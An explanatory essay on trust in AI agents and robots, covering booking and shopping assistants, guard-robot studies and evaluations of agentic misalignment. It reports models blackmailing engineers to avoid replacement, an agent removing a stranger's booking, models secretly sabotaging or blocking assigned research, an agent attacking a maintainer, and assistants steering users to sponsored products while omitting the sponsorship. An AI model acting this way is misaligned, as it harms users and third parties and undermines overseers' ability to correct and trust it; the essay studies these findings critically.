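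In Köbis and colleagues' study, written instructions produced about as much cheating as explicit rules did. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary AI agents, which people also control by typing. But the study's agents had only one task, so telling them to report high numbers meant telling them to lie. Andrew's agent could choose among many methods. "Move me to the top of the list" is also a written instruction, but it works more like the dial because it specifies a result and lets the agent decide how to get it.

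Vagueness may protect a user legally as well as morally. According to IBTimes UK, three Australian computer offences could cover what the agent did, and all require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew apparently didn't know until afterwards. That requirement would also help a less scrupulous user who preferred not to know.

### What happens when users reward results

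An agent's benevolence towards its user conflicts with its integrity towards other people when the user can gain at their expense. In those cases, an agent that always favours its user will act unfairly. A fair agent will sometimes have to report that it couldn't get what the user asked for, such as a place in a class that is already full.

People don't always want an agent to put its user first. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants were asked to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, although the perceived risk of injury affected their choice. No driver was really in danger, however, so participants risked nothing by choosing the pedestrians.

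In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people use agents' past die reports to choose one to act for them. With money involved, people preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

Most users would never knowingly make that choice, but they can do so by accident if they judge agents by results. Suppose one agent reports its die rolls truthfully and another adds a point to every roll below six. After ten rolls each, the cheat will have earned more about 86% of the time. After 50, it will have earned more over 99% of the time. A user who keeps whichever agent earns more will almost always end up with the cheat, and will think she has picked the more able one. A longer record normally helps a user judge an agent's ability, but here it makes her more likely to choose the dishonest agent.

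Unfairness to other people also doesn't get corrected the way mistakes usually do. A user has a reason to investigate when her agent's mistake costs her money, but when the agent takes something from a stranger, she sees a good result, and the stranger may never find out which agent was responsible.

An unfair agent can still hurt its user if the other side notices. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) studied people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. The gap disappeared when AI agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly. A firm that negotiates with the same suppliers every year therefore has much more reason to want a fair agent for its own sake than someone booking gym classes among strangers.

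As with coding agents, a run of easy successes is weak evidence of an agent's integrity. An agent gives better evidence when it reports that it couldn't book a class because the class was full. If an agent succeeds at something that should have been impossible, its user has good reason to ask how it did so.

She can also set limits before the agent starts, such as forbidding it to cancel or change anything that belongs to someone else. Both sets of experiments give some support for this, since deciding in advance seems to make people think about what is fair, and a specific ban was the instruction that worked best on the models. But she has to foresee the problem, and few people would expect a booking agent to remove a stranger.

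Köbis and colleagues advise against designs that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. For a booking agent, this could mean telling the user that it can only move them up the list by removing someone else, and asking whether to go ahead. The agent should ask such questions rarely enough that users still read them. Some users would still say yes. A quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules in the dice task cheated for at most 25 cents, so gyms will still need booking software that doesn't let one customer cancel another's place.

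## Guard robots that put themselves or people first

The agent that booked Andrew's gym class harmed a stranger to benefit its user, and a guard robot could harm one to protect itself. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues ran online experiments on what makes people trust a robot that can use force. In two of them, they varied what people heard about the robot's intentions.

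### A robot with a strobe light

In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed participants a video of a robot checking visitors' badges at the entrance checkpoint of a secure building. The robot lets two men through but refuses a third and directs him to the main security facility. He looks confused and steps forward to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, signals that it may use force, and fires a high-intensity strobe light at him until he covers his eyes and moves away. The team designed the scene to leave viewers unsure whether the man or the robot was at fault.

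The 200 viewers rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. One benevolence item was "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare." A separate ten-item scale measured trust, defined as willingness to rely on the robot. The robot averaged about 4.5 for ability, 4.1 for integrity and only 2.8 for benevolence. Viewers thought it was fairly good at its job but understandably doubted that it cared about people, since they had watched it dazzle a confused man.

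These viewers were neither the robot's operators nor visitors at its gate, so their answers are better evidence of public acceptance than of how a security chief would use the robot. Gallimore and colleagues also did not check whether viewers believed the robot could hurt anyone.

### Reliability, intent and discretion

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a similar video. It varied whether the robot was reliable and which of four versions of its "stated social intent" participants received, making eight groups. The robot's reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness. Its stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness but apparently not trust, which suggests that someone can believe a robot means well and still not want to depend on it.

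The study did not find an effect on trust, but this is weak evidence that there was none. If the groups were equal in size, 80 people received each statement. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

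The follow-up, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), did find an effect on trust. Lyons and colleagues asked 340 people about a guard robot described as having either benevolent or self-protective intent, and more or less authority to make its own decisions. People trusted the benevolent robot more. On several measures, the effect of intent also depended on the robot's authority, which the researchers take as a sign that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion to act on it.

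If a human guard must press a button to fire the robot's strobe, a visitor depends mostly on the guard's intentions, but if the robot decides for itself, she depends on what its designers told it to protect.

But interactions are harder to detect than overall effects. Even in the simplest design, with two levels of authority and two of intent, a study of 340 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but an interaction would have to be twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. A study that tests several interactions also has more chances of a false positive. There is therefore better evidence that benevolence raises trust than that discretion strengthens the effect.

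In both studies, people were more willing to see such robots in military settings than in public ones. Gallimore and colleagues had found the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, their viewers' desire to use the robot averaged 3.5 for a military installation, 2.4 for a hospital and 2.0 for a home.

### Who trusted the robot

In the 2019 study, women trusted the robot more than men did, with average ratings of 3.89 and 3.39. The ratings overlapped heavily, so a randomly chosen woman would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen man only about 60% of the time. Women also rated the robot's ability and benevolence higher, but not its integrity. The robot had a male voice and all three visitors were men, so male viewers may have found it easier to imagine being dazzled.

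People's general beliefs about machines were also linked to their trust in the robot. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed the video to 316 people and measured their "perfect automation schema". This consists of an expectation that automated systems perform almost perfectly and an all-or-none belief that a system that makes one error is no good. Each part separately predicted trust, as did agreeableness. High expectations also predicted whether people wanted such robots to be used.

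Someone who holds both beliefs may trust the machine too much before its first error and too little afterwards, perhaps rejecting it even when it is still better than the alternative. This is a guess, because Lyons and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, but it suggests that the same statement or mistake will affect two operators differently.

### Explanations that appeal to honesty or fairness

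Raising trust is useful only if the robot deserves it. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) measured whether trust was deserved, using a less dangerous agent. In each of 15 rounds, participants guessed the calories in a plate of food, saw an AI assistant's guess and explanation, and chose which guess to submit. The assistant was right in 11 rounds.

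The researchers randomly assigned 160 people to four kinds of explanation. The baseline gave a source and an answer. The other three began by declaring that the agent valued honesty, transparency or fairness. The honesty version then stressed how uncertain the agent was, the transparency version how it had reached its answer, and the fairness version where its data might be biased.

Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when the participant chose the party she thought was better at the task and that party's guess was in fact closer. The last column of the table adds the cases in which she chose the closer guess (or an equally close one) though she had said she trusted the other party more.

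| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Overtrust | Undertrust | Chose the closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 77.0% |

Only the fairness explanations significantly improved appropriate trust, raising its odds by about 80%, but they hardly improved people's choices. The rise from 74.5% to 77.0% could easily be due to chance, and overtrust rose by about as much as undertrust fell. The main change was that people's stated beliefs agreed better with their choices and with the facts. This may partly reflect how the study recorded belief, since anyone who forgot to tick a box saying the agent was better was counted as trusting themselves.

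Participants' ratings on a "trust meter" built up and recovered better with the honesty explanations, but appropriate trust was nearly the same as in the baseline. An earlier poster by Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2023) also found that honesty explanations produced the highest reported trust of the three.

The fairness explanations may have worked better because they gave people information they could reason with. In one, the agent disclosed that the people who had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all from a Western population and that none were chefs. A participant who often cooks curry could use that information, but would learn much less from "I think it is important to be honest", which a dishonest agent could also say.

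### What a statement of intent is worth

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if its sender loses nothing by sending it. Such a message is evidence of good intent only if well-meaning senders are more likely to send it than others are.

Suppose that half of all guard robots put people first. If every maker claims this about its robot, a visitor who reads the claim should still put the chance that it's true at 50%. If 95% of the people-first robots and 80% of the others carry the claim, she should raise it only to 54%. Now suppose she learns instead that a robot let a visitor damage it when it could have used its strobe. If 60% of the people-first robots would do that but only 10% of the others, the chance rises from 50% to 86%. Restraint is better evidence than the claim because the robot accepted damage, just as soldiers learn more about an officer's concern for them when he shares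 their danger than when he gives a speech.

Participants in the guard-robot experiments had little reason to make this calculation, because researchers told them what the robot intended and nobody was trying to deceive them. The experiments therefore show that people care about a robot's intent when they believe the description of it, but not that a real buyer should believe the description, particularly if the maker has a commercial reason to write it.

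A published statement is still useful as a standard for judging conduct. If a maker promises that its robot will accept damage before it uses force, a buyer can look for cases where the robot used force to avoid damage. An AI company can also train a model on its statement of principles, which may change how the model behaves.

### What models did when facing replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested how AI models acted in fictional companies where they faced replacement, or where their assigned goal conflicted with what the company wanted. The models could escape these situations by doing something harmful, such as blackmail.

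In the best-known test, most of the models chose blackmail, threatening to expose an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

The tests put models in situations where blackmail was both available and tempting. Few users will ever create such a situation, so these percentages don't estimate how often an agent will blackmail its user at work. But the tests do show that a model that is polite and helpful in ordinary conversation can act very differently when its goal conflicts with its user's wishes.

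The tests also can't show why the models did it. In Anthropic's later investigation, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. They think that when it faced a dilemma as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in science fiction might.

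Two findings support this account. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the training had attached good behaviour to one character. Further training on made-up stories about admirable AIs also reduced the bad behaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, training on such stories and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. So written principles can change behaviour, but 19% is still far too high for an agent with access to someone's email.

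### What later models did

According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test. The score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Kutasov and colleagues disclose that both trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models did. Haiku 4.5 also often misreported negotiations in Pan and colleagues' study, so an agent that passes this test can still mislead its user about a price.

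The later Claude models did not train on those scenarios, so their zeros are better evidence. But Anthropic's 2025 report was public by then, so a newer model's training data may have included descriptions of the test.

The training experiments also suggest why good behaviour on one test may not carry over to other situations. When the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved behaviour more widely.

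*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, a model working as a research agent in an AI laboratory had to run an experiment that it had previously objected to because it was concerned about the welfare of AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Of the other 11 models, only one interfered secretly, and only once, but nine openly changed or blocked the work without permission, each in 5 to 13 of its 20 runs.

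An operator shouldn't use these numbers to rank models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might have failed in a version they never tried. By the 3/*n* bound, a model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still do so about 15% of the time in this same scenario.

The models may also have known they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that possibility in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8), so the suspicion doesn't obviously explain the behaviour. Recognising a test is a more serious problem when a model behaves well. The model gives up almost nothing by doing so in a test, and its good conduct may be no better as evidence than a statement of intent.

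### Whether "self-interest" is the right word

A model that blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced does what a self-interested employee might do. Lynch and colleagues similarly define agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions". They also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer to reverse the decision.

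People who use the word can fairly say that the cause makes little difference to the victim. The Next Web makes this point about the defence that the AI was only playing an evil AI. An engineer who receives a threat has the same problem whether the model has a drive to survive or is imitating a character that has one.

The argument against calling this behaviour self-interested is that self-interest implies a fairly stable interest, and the behaviour doesn't look stable. It changed with the name of the AI in the scenario and with training on stories about other matters. Even when a model acted to avoid being shut down, it may have done so to finish its assigned task, which is closer to excessive loyalty to the task.

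Many of the newer failures don't benefit the model in any obvious way. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from his investors a payment to himself. In a different run of the same scenario, it disobeyed his orders and warned the investors. The model gained nothing from obeying too much in the first run or too little in the second.

None of this proves that models lack motives, because training and circumstances also change what people want. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Lynch and colleagues treat that reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what caused the action.

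"Self-interest" therefore seems a fair description of what some models did in the 2025 tests, but it explains poorly why they did it. The term fits the guard robot even less well, because a rule requiring a robot to protect itself may just serve its owner's interest in protecting an expensive piece of property.

The choice of word matters to an operator because it affects which remedy she tries. If agents misbehaved only to save themselves, she could prevent it by never letting them learn that she planned to replace them, but that would not have prevented the hidden payment. Limiting what the agent can do without permission helps under either explanation. If a guard robot needs a person's consent to fire its strobe, it can't dazzle a visitor just to save itself, as long as the person has enough time and evidence to refuse.

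## Shopping assistants that may serve the seller

A shopping assistant can work against its user even if it has no interests of its own, because the company that runs it may earn more when the user buys one product rather than another. An airline might pay a travel site a commission, and the site might then tell its assistant to favour that airline. A shop that builds its own assistant has a reason to favour more expensive items even without outside payment. Sellers can also influence an assistant they have no contract with, since they decide how their products appear online. Cherep and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* that the way options are presented affects what agents choose.

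Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* that an automated decision can be technically correct and still benefit sellers and platforms at the user's expense. The user may see nothing wrong with such a decision.

### The comparison with a human broker

A broker who works on commission has the same conflict of interest. His clients can ask who pays him, treat his recommendations with skepticism, or go to an adviser who charges them a fee instead. In some professions, the law also makes an adviser a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests first. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for holding AI agents to that standard. Companies might object that nobody understands the models well enough to guarantee they would meet it. The article answers that this would be a reason not to deploy the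 models, rather than to leave them unregulated.

Unlike the broker, a model doesn't earn a commission and needs only an instruction to favor the seller. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether the size of the commission affects which flights a model recommends. They told the models how much money the user had ($400 to $200,000) and what share of the fare the company would earn (1%, 10% or 20%). They modeled each recommendation as a weighted sum of the user's benefit, which shrinks as the fare takes up more of the user's money, and the company's benefit, which grows with the commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but inconsistently to the commission.

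A broker would presumably push harder for a 20% commission than for a 1% commission. A small commission is less reassuring with an assistant, because the company's instruction may have the same effect whatever the rate. Wu and colleagues add that some models already recommended sponsored flights so often that they had little room to increase. The same instruction also reaches every customer at once, while a bad broker harms only his own clients.

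### How often models favour the sponsor

In the main experiment, 23 models acted as a travel site's assistant. The site's standing instructions named some airlines as sponsors and suggested, but did not require, that the assistant prioritise them. The model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and lists the prices as $1,200 to $1,500 for the sponsored flight and $500 to $700 for the other, with comparable schedules.

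Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. At the midpoints of the price ranges, the sponsored flight cost $750 more. A user who always took the advice would overpay by about $620 on average with Grok 4.1 Fast and $210 with Claude Opus 4.5.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so a user who checked those details would have found nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it left out the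 sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were following instructions, so the results don't show that any real assistant steers its users. This is correct, and it is why the results matter. If models follow such instructions, a user's protection depends on what the company has told the assistant, which she can't see. The post also argues that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller may prefer to pay more for a better airline. This objection is weaker because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so sponsored airlines weren't better on average.

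When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Having the user ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation worked much better. Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of twelve models. The request cut sponsored choices from 46.9% to 1.0% on ten openly available models, most of which had not been in the original study, and from 53% to zero on two OpenAI models. The table probably worked because the flights differed mainly in price, which is hard to overlook in its own column. It would help less with a sofa or an insurance policy, and the assistant still decides which products go into the table.

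Some of these numbers are sensitive to how the replies were scored. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because the model they used to grade the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. They also report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. But they counted any reply that contained a phrase like "payday loan", which could include a warning against one. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but by the 3/*n* bound, finding no mistakes in 30 replies would only rule out an overcount above about 10%.

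### Whether shoppers notice

No people took part in those tests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

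| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

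(Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were. It counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Moving from a search page to a neutral chat made no significant difference, but persuasion changed the choice of about one participant in three compared with the neutral chat. Only 22.3% of participants in the persuasion group reported any bias.

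The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels. Salvi and colleagues call this effect non-significant, but the result is compatible with a true drop of about 12 points as well as with no drop. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the labelled group took part in a separate study about three weeks later. Even with a 12-point drop, almost half of people would still choose a sponsored book.

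The models' tactics may explain this. They wrote more about sponsored books, an average of 67 extra words in the persuasion group. But the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A label shows which book is sponsored, but not that the assistant has undersold the others.

It isn't clear that these shoppers lost anything. The sponsored books were chosen at random, and when the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, participants in every group kept the book at similar rates, between 30% and 39%. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that rate fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. In the flight tests, models recommended worse deals, but the tests had no real buyers. Real people did follow the steering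 in the book experiment, and they would plausibly also follow it to a worse deal, but neither study tested this with buyers' own money.

Disclosure may work better on subjects other than shopping. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less about policy issues when they knew it was meant to persuade them, although only 79% of those who received the disclosure remembered it afterwards. Unlike people who already have a view on a policy, a shopper who asks for a suggestion may have no opinion to defend yet.

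### What the providers promise

Companies have good reason to want assistants to mention their brands. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), which studied the browsing records of consenting users, found that a mention can attract people who had shown no earlier interest in the brand.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its help page says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its answers. Labelled ads appear below an answer and, in a new test, while ChatGPT generates an image. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes* (2026), only free accounts and the $8-a-month Go plan show ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages.

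A separate model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, picks the ads. It turns the conversation into search queries, and advertisers with matching ads compete in an auction, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that OpenAI trained the orchestrator to consider an ad's value to the user before its value to the advertiser.

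Microsoft also promises to keep sponsored content from influencing answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Google has shown ads with AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, on desktop computers since May 2025. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, went the other way and dropped its ads in February 2026 for the sake of users' trust. The source for this is weak, an unsigned web page called *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*

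If OpenAI keeps its promise, a ChatGPT ad is most like the neutral chat in the book experiment, which hardly changed what people chose. That makes the promise valuable, but users can't easily verify it because they don't see the answer they would have got if nobody had paid. The differences in bargaining skill in Project Deal were also unseen.

OpenAI is also under considerable commercial pressure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) puts its ad business at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* gives the revenue target as $2.5 billion and notes that Facebook and Google also made pledges about trust. Researchers are already studying how a chatbot could fit ads into the conversation itself without interrupting it, as Duke University's Fuqua School of Business describes in *Advertising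 in the Age of AI Conversations*.

Infobae reports that from January the European Union will require OpenAI to publish a register of its ads, including each advertiser, its targeting and its reach. The register will show who bought the labelled ads, but not whether money influenced an unlabelled answer. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. A complete ban on ads could make the service worse, because in the economic model of *Monetizing Intelligence* ad revenue helps pay for its quality.

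### What people say they would allow

Surveys differ widely on how far people would let an agent shop for them. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026. According to The Paypers, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested, although 68% used an agent for a personal task at least once a week. According to Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents*, Ping Identity, which sells identity checks, found that 42% of consumers would let an agent spend no more than $100 and 22% would allow no transactions.

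Consumers were much more welcoming in a survey of over 25,000 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* reports that 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them.

The results look less contradictory when sorted by how much control people would give up.

| What people would allow | Survey | Share |
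|---|---|---|
| Tasks such as negotiating, reordering or handling complaints | Accenture | 74% |
| Making the final choice before payment, within set limits | Accenture | 32% |
| Access to financial information | SEON | 15% |
| Completing purchases without approval | Accenture | 9% |
| Routine transactions without final approval | Ping Identity | 3% |

Accenture and Ping Identity got nearly the same result when they asked about purchases without approval. The large numbers come from questions that are easier to say yes to. People may be "willing to allow" something they aren't "comfortable with". When asked to imagine a "personal" agent, they presumably picture one that works for them, while a question about card details makes them think of fraud. Comparing the agent with a best friend is also a poor measure of trust, since the friend may be bad at shopping.

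The answer options in Ping Identity's survey also affect how to read its results. 56% were fine with AI for low-stakes support, 29% with recommendations, 5% with actions they approved and 3% with routine transactions made without their approval. These shares add up to 93%, which suggests that each person could choose only one answer. If so, the 5% leaves out people who would accept approved actions but thought another answer fit their view better. This would explain why only 8% chose either kind of action even though only 22% would forbid all transactions.

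Openness to letting AI make decisions independently also varies by country, so an average over many countries depends on which ones it includes. In Ping Identity's survey, 70% of people in India were open to it.

The sponsors chose the questions and decided which answers to publicise, and each headline suits its sponsor's business. Reports of worried customers help companies sell fraud prevention and identity checks, and reports of eager customers help a consultancy sell advice on adopting AI. None of this shows that the sponsors altered their data.

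### What early users handed over

Records of behaviour avoid the problem of wording. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that can operate websites. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet between July and October 2025. The study counted an interaction as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application. Of the agentic interactions, 55% were for personal use, 30% for work and 16% for education.

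The tasks were mostly mundane, such as researching and editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. Searching for a product is much less risky than buying one, so this fits the surveys' finding that people grow more cautious as the agent gets closer to payment. But the study can't confirm that finding, because it recorded only the tasks people handed over, not the ones they considered handing over but didn't. It also counted queries rather than people, so heavy users have more influence on the results.

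Comet was new at the time, and its users were early adopters, who are probably more comfortable with technology than most people. We therefore can't infer from their behaviour whether the cautious half of SEON's sample would change their minds after using an agent. Under the strict definition, SEON's own figure may be too high, because some of the 68% who said they used an agent weekly may have meant a chatbot that only answers questions.

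Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that he expects people to develop "calibrated trust" through experience. That seems likely for an agent's ability, since users find out whether their groceries arrived. Experience is less likely to show them whether the agent favored the seller, because an order chosen for the seller's benefit arrives just as promptly as any other.

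### Safeguards that limit losses and safeguards that inform

When SEON asked people what would increase their trust in agents, 50% chose human support when something goes wrong, 42% the ability to reverse mistakes and 39% strong identity checks. The first two limit the loss after a failure. Identity checks can keep out an impostor, but they don't show whose interests the real assistant serves.

A spending limit reduces *L*, the loss in the checking rule, even if the user has completely misjudged the agent. It works best when a bank or card company enforces it, because an agent could lose track of a limit typed into its prompt. Stewart Gloster and colleagues recall that Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an email agent to confirm before acting, but her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages.

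But a spending limit is a poor defence against steering, which can make the user pay slightly more on many purchases. Suppose an assistant with a $100 limit buys something every week for $60 that was available elsewhere for $50. The user pays an extra $520 a year without the assistant ever reaching the limit.

Being able to reverse a purchase only helps a user who knows that something went wrong. In the book experiment, more than three quarters of the people in the persuasion group had noticed no bias, so they would have had no reason to return anything. A right of return does make it less risky to try an agent on a small purchase, and 31% of Accenture's respondents said a successful low-risk transaction could make them more willing to trust one. They would learn from it whether the agent can complete a purchase, but they still wouldn't know whether it got them the best deal.

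Liability rules shift the user's loss to someone else. In SEON's survey, 65% of the 885 people who gave an opinion thought the company behind the agent should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction. But a sponsored recommendation usually isn't fraud, so such a rule wouldn't cover it, though a fiduciary duty might. If a company accepts liability voluntarily, that can also be evidence of its loyalty to users. An offer to refund the difference whenever the assistant chose a more expensive sponsored product would cost a disloyal company much more than a loyal one, so it would be better evidence than a statement of principles.

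Disclosure is the safeguard most directly meant to help people judge, and it helped somewhat. People were about twice as accurate at spotting sponsored books with labels as without. Disclosure would probably help more if shoppers also asked for a comparison table or put the same question to another company's assistant.

Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of assistants' instructions and behaviour. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no ads, so an auditor could put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads, using the same model for both, and count how often each recommended an advertiser. If steering were as strong as the open persuasion in the book experiment, about 30 questions to each kind of account would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Hidden persuasion would take about 180, far more than one shopper is likely to ask, but easy for a regulator or a consumer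 magazine.

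## Soldiers who judged their leaders in Iraq

Before soldiers follow a lieutenant into combat, they have to judge him by what they have already seen him do, and a wrong judgment may kill them. They can't test him the way an auditor tests an AI shopping assistant, by asking the same question hundreds of times and counting how often the answer favours an advertiser. In 2003 Patrick Sweeney, a US Army officer, asked soldiers in Iraq what they looked for in a leader.

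Sweeney was working on a doctorate in social psychology when General David Petraeus asked him to interrupt it and help with the invasion. According to Wake Forest University School of Business' *Patrick Sweeney research featured in 'The 3 C's of Trust'*, he quickly designed surveys, gave them to officers, sergeants and enlisted soldiers, and analysed the answers for his dissertation when he got home. That account places the survey "during the fight for Baghdad", but Sweeney's *The Importance of Moral Courage* dates the research to May 2003 and quotes soldiers at an airbase in northern Iraq. Baghdad had fallen in early April, so these soldiers were probably still in danger but no longer in the middle of the invasion.

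Sweeney was hardly neutral, since he writes in *Trust*, the book chapter that presents the research, that 24 years of leading Army organisations had convinced him that trust makes soldiers follow willingly. He was also an officer asking soldiers about officers, so some may have answered more kindly than they felt. Still, it made sense to ask the soldiers rather than their leaders. *The Human Dimensions of Operations* (2014), a Canadian book on military psychology, describes research by Samuel Stouffer in which 83% of 53 US company commanders overestimated how proud their soldiers were of the company.

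### Competence, character and caring

Sweeney lists, in order of importance, ten attributes of a leader whom soldiers would trust in combat. He also reduces soldiers' grounds for trust to competence, character and caring, which roughly match ability, integrity and benevolence in the standard model of trust.

| Sweeney's ground | Standard model | Attributes, with their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability | Competent (1), self-controlled under stress (5), confident (6) |
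| Character | Integrity | Honest (3), leads by example (4), courageous (7), has a strong sense of duty (10) |
| Caring | Benevolence | Loyal (2), shares information (8), has a personal connection with subordinates (9) |

(Several attributes would fit in more than one row.)

Loyalty ranked second and a personal connection only ninth, although both are caring attributes. Soldiers seem to have cared more about whether a leader would protect them than about whether he was friendly.

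Danger probably helps explain why competence came first. *When timing is key* cites several studies in which firefighters paid more attention to a leader's ability than to his benevolence during an operation. In the debriefing, when they were less vulnerable, benevolence mattered more. A Canadian soldier quoted in *The Human Dimensions of Operations* similarly said that competence, concern for the troops and predictability mattered most in combat.

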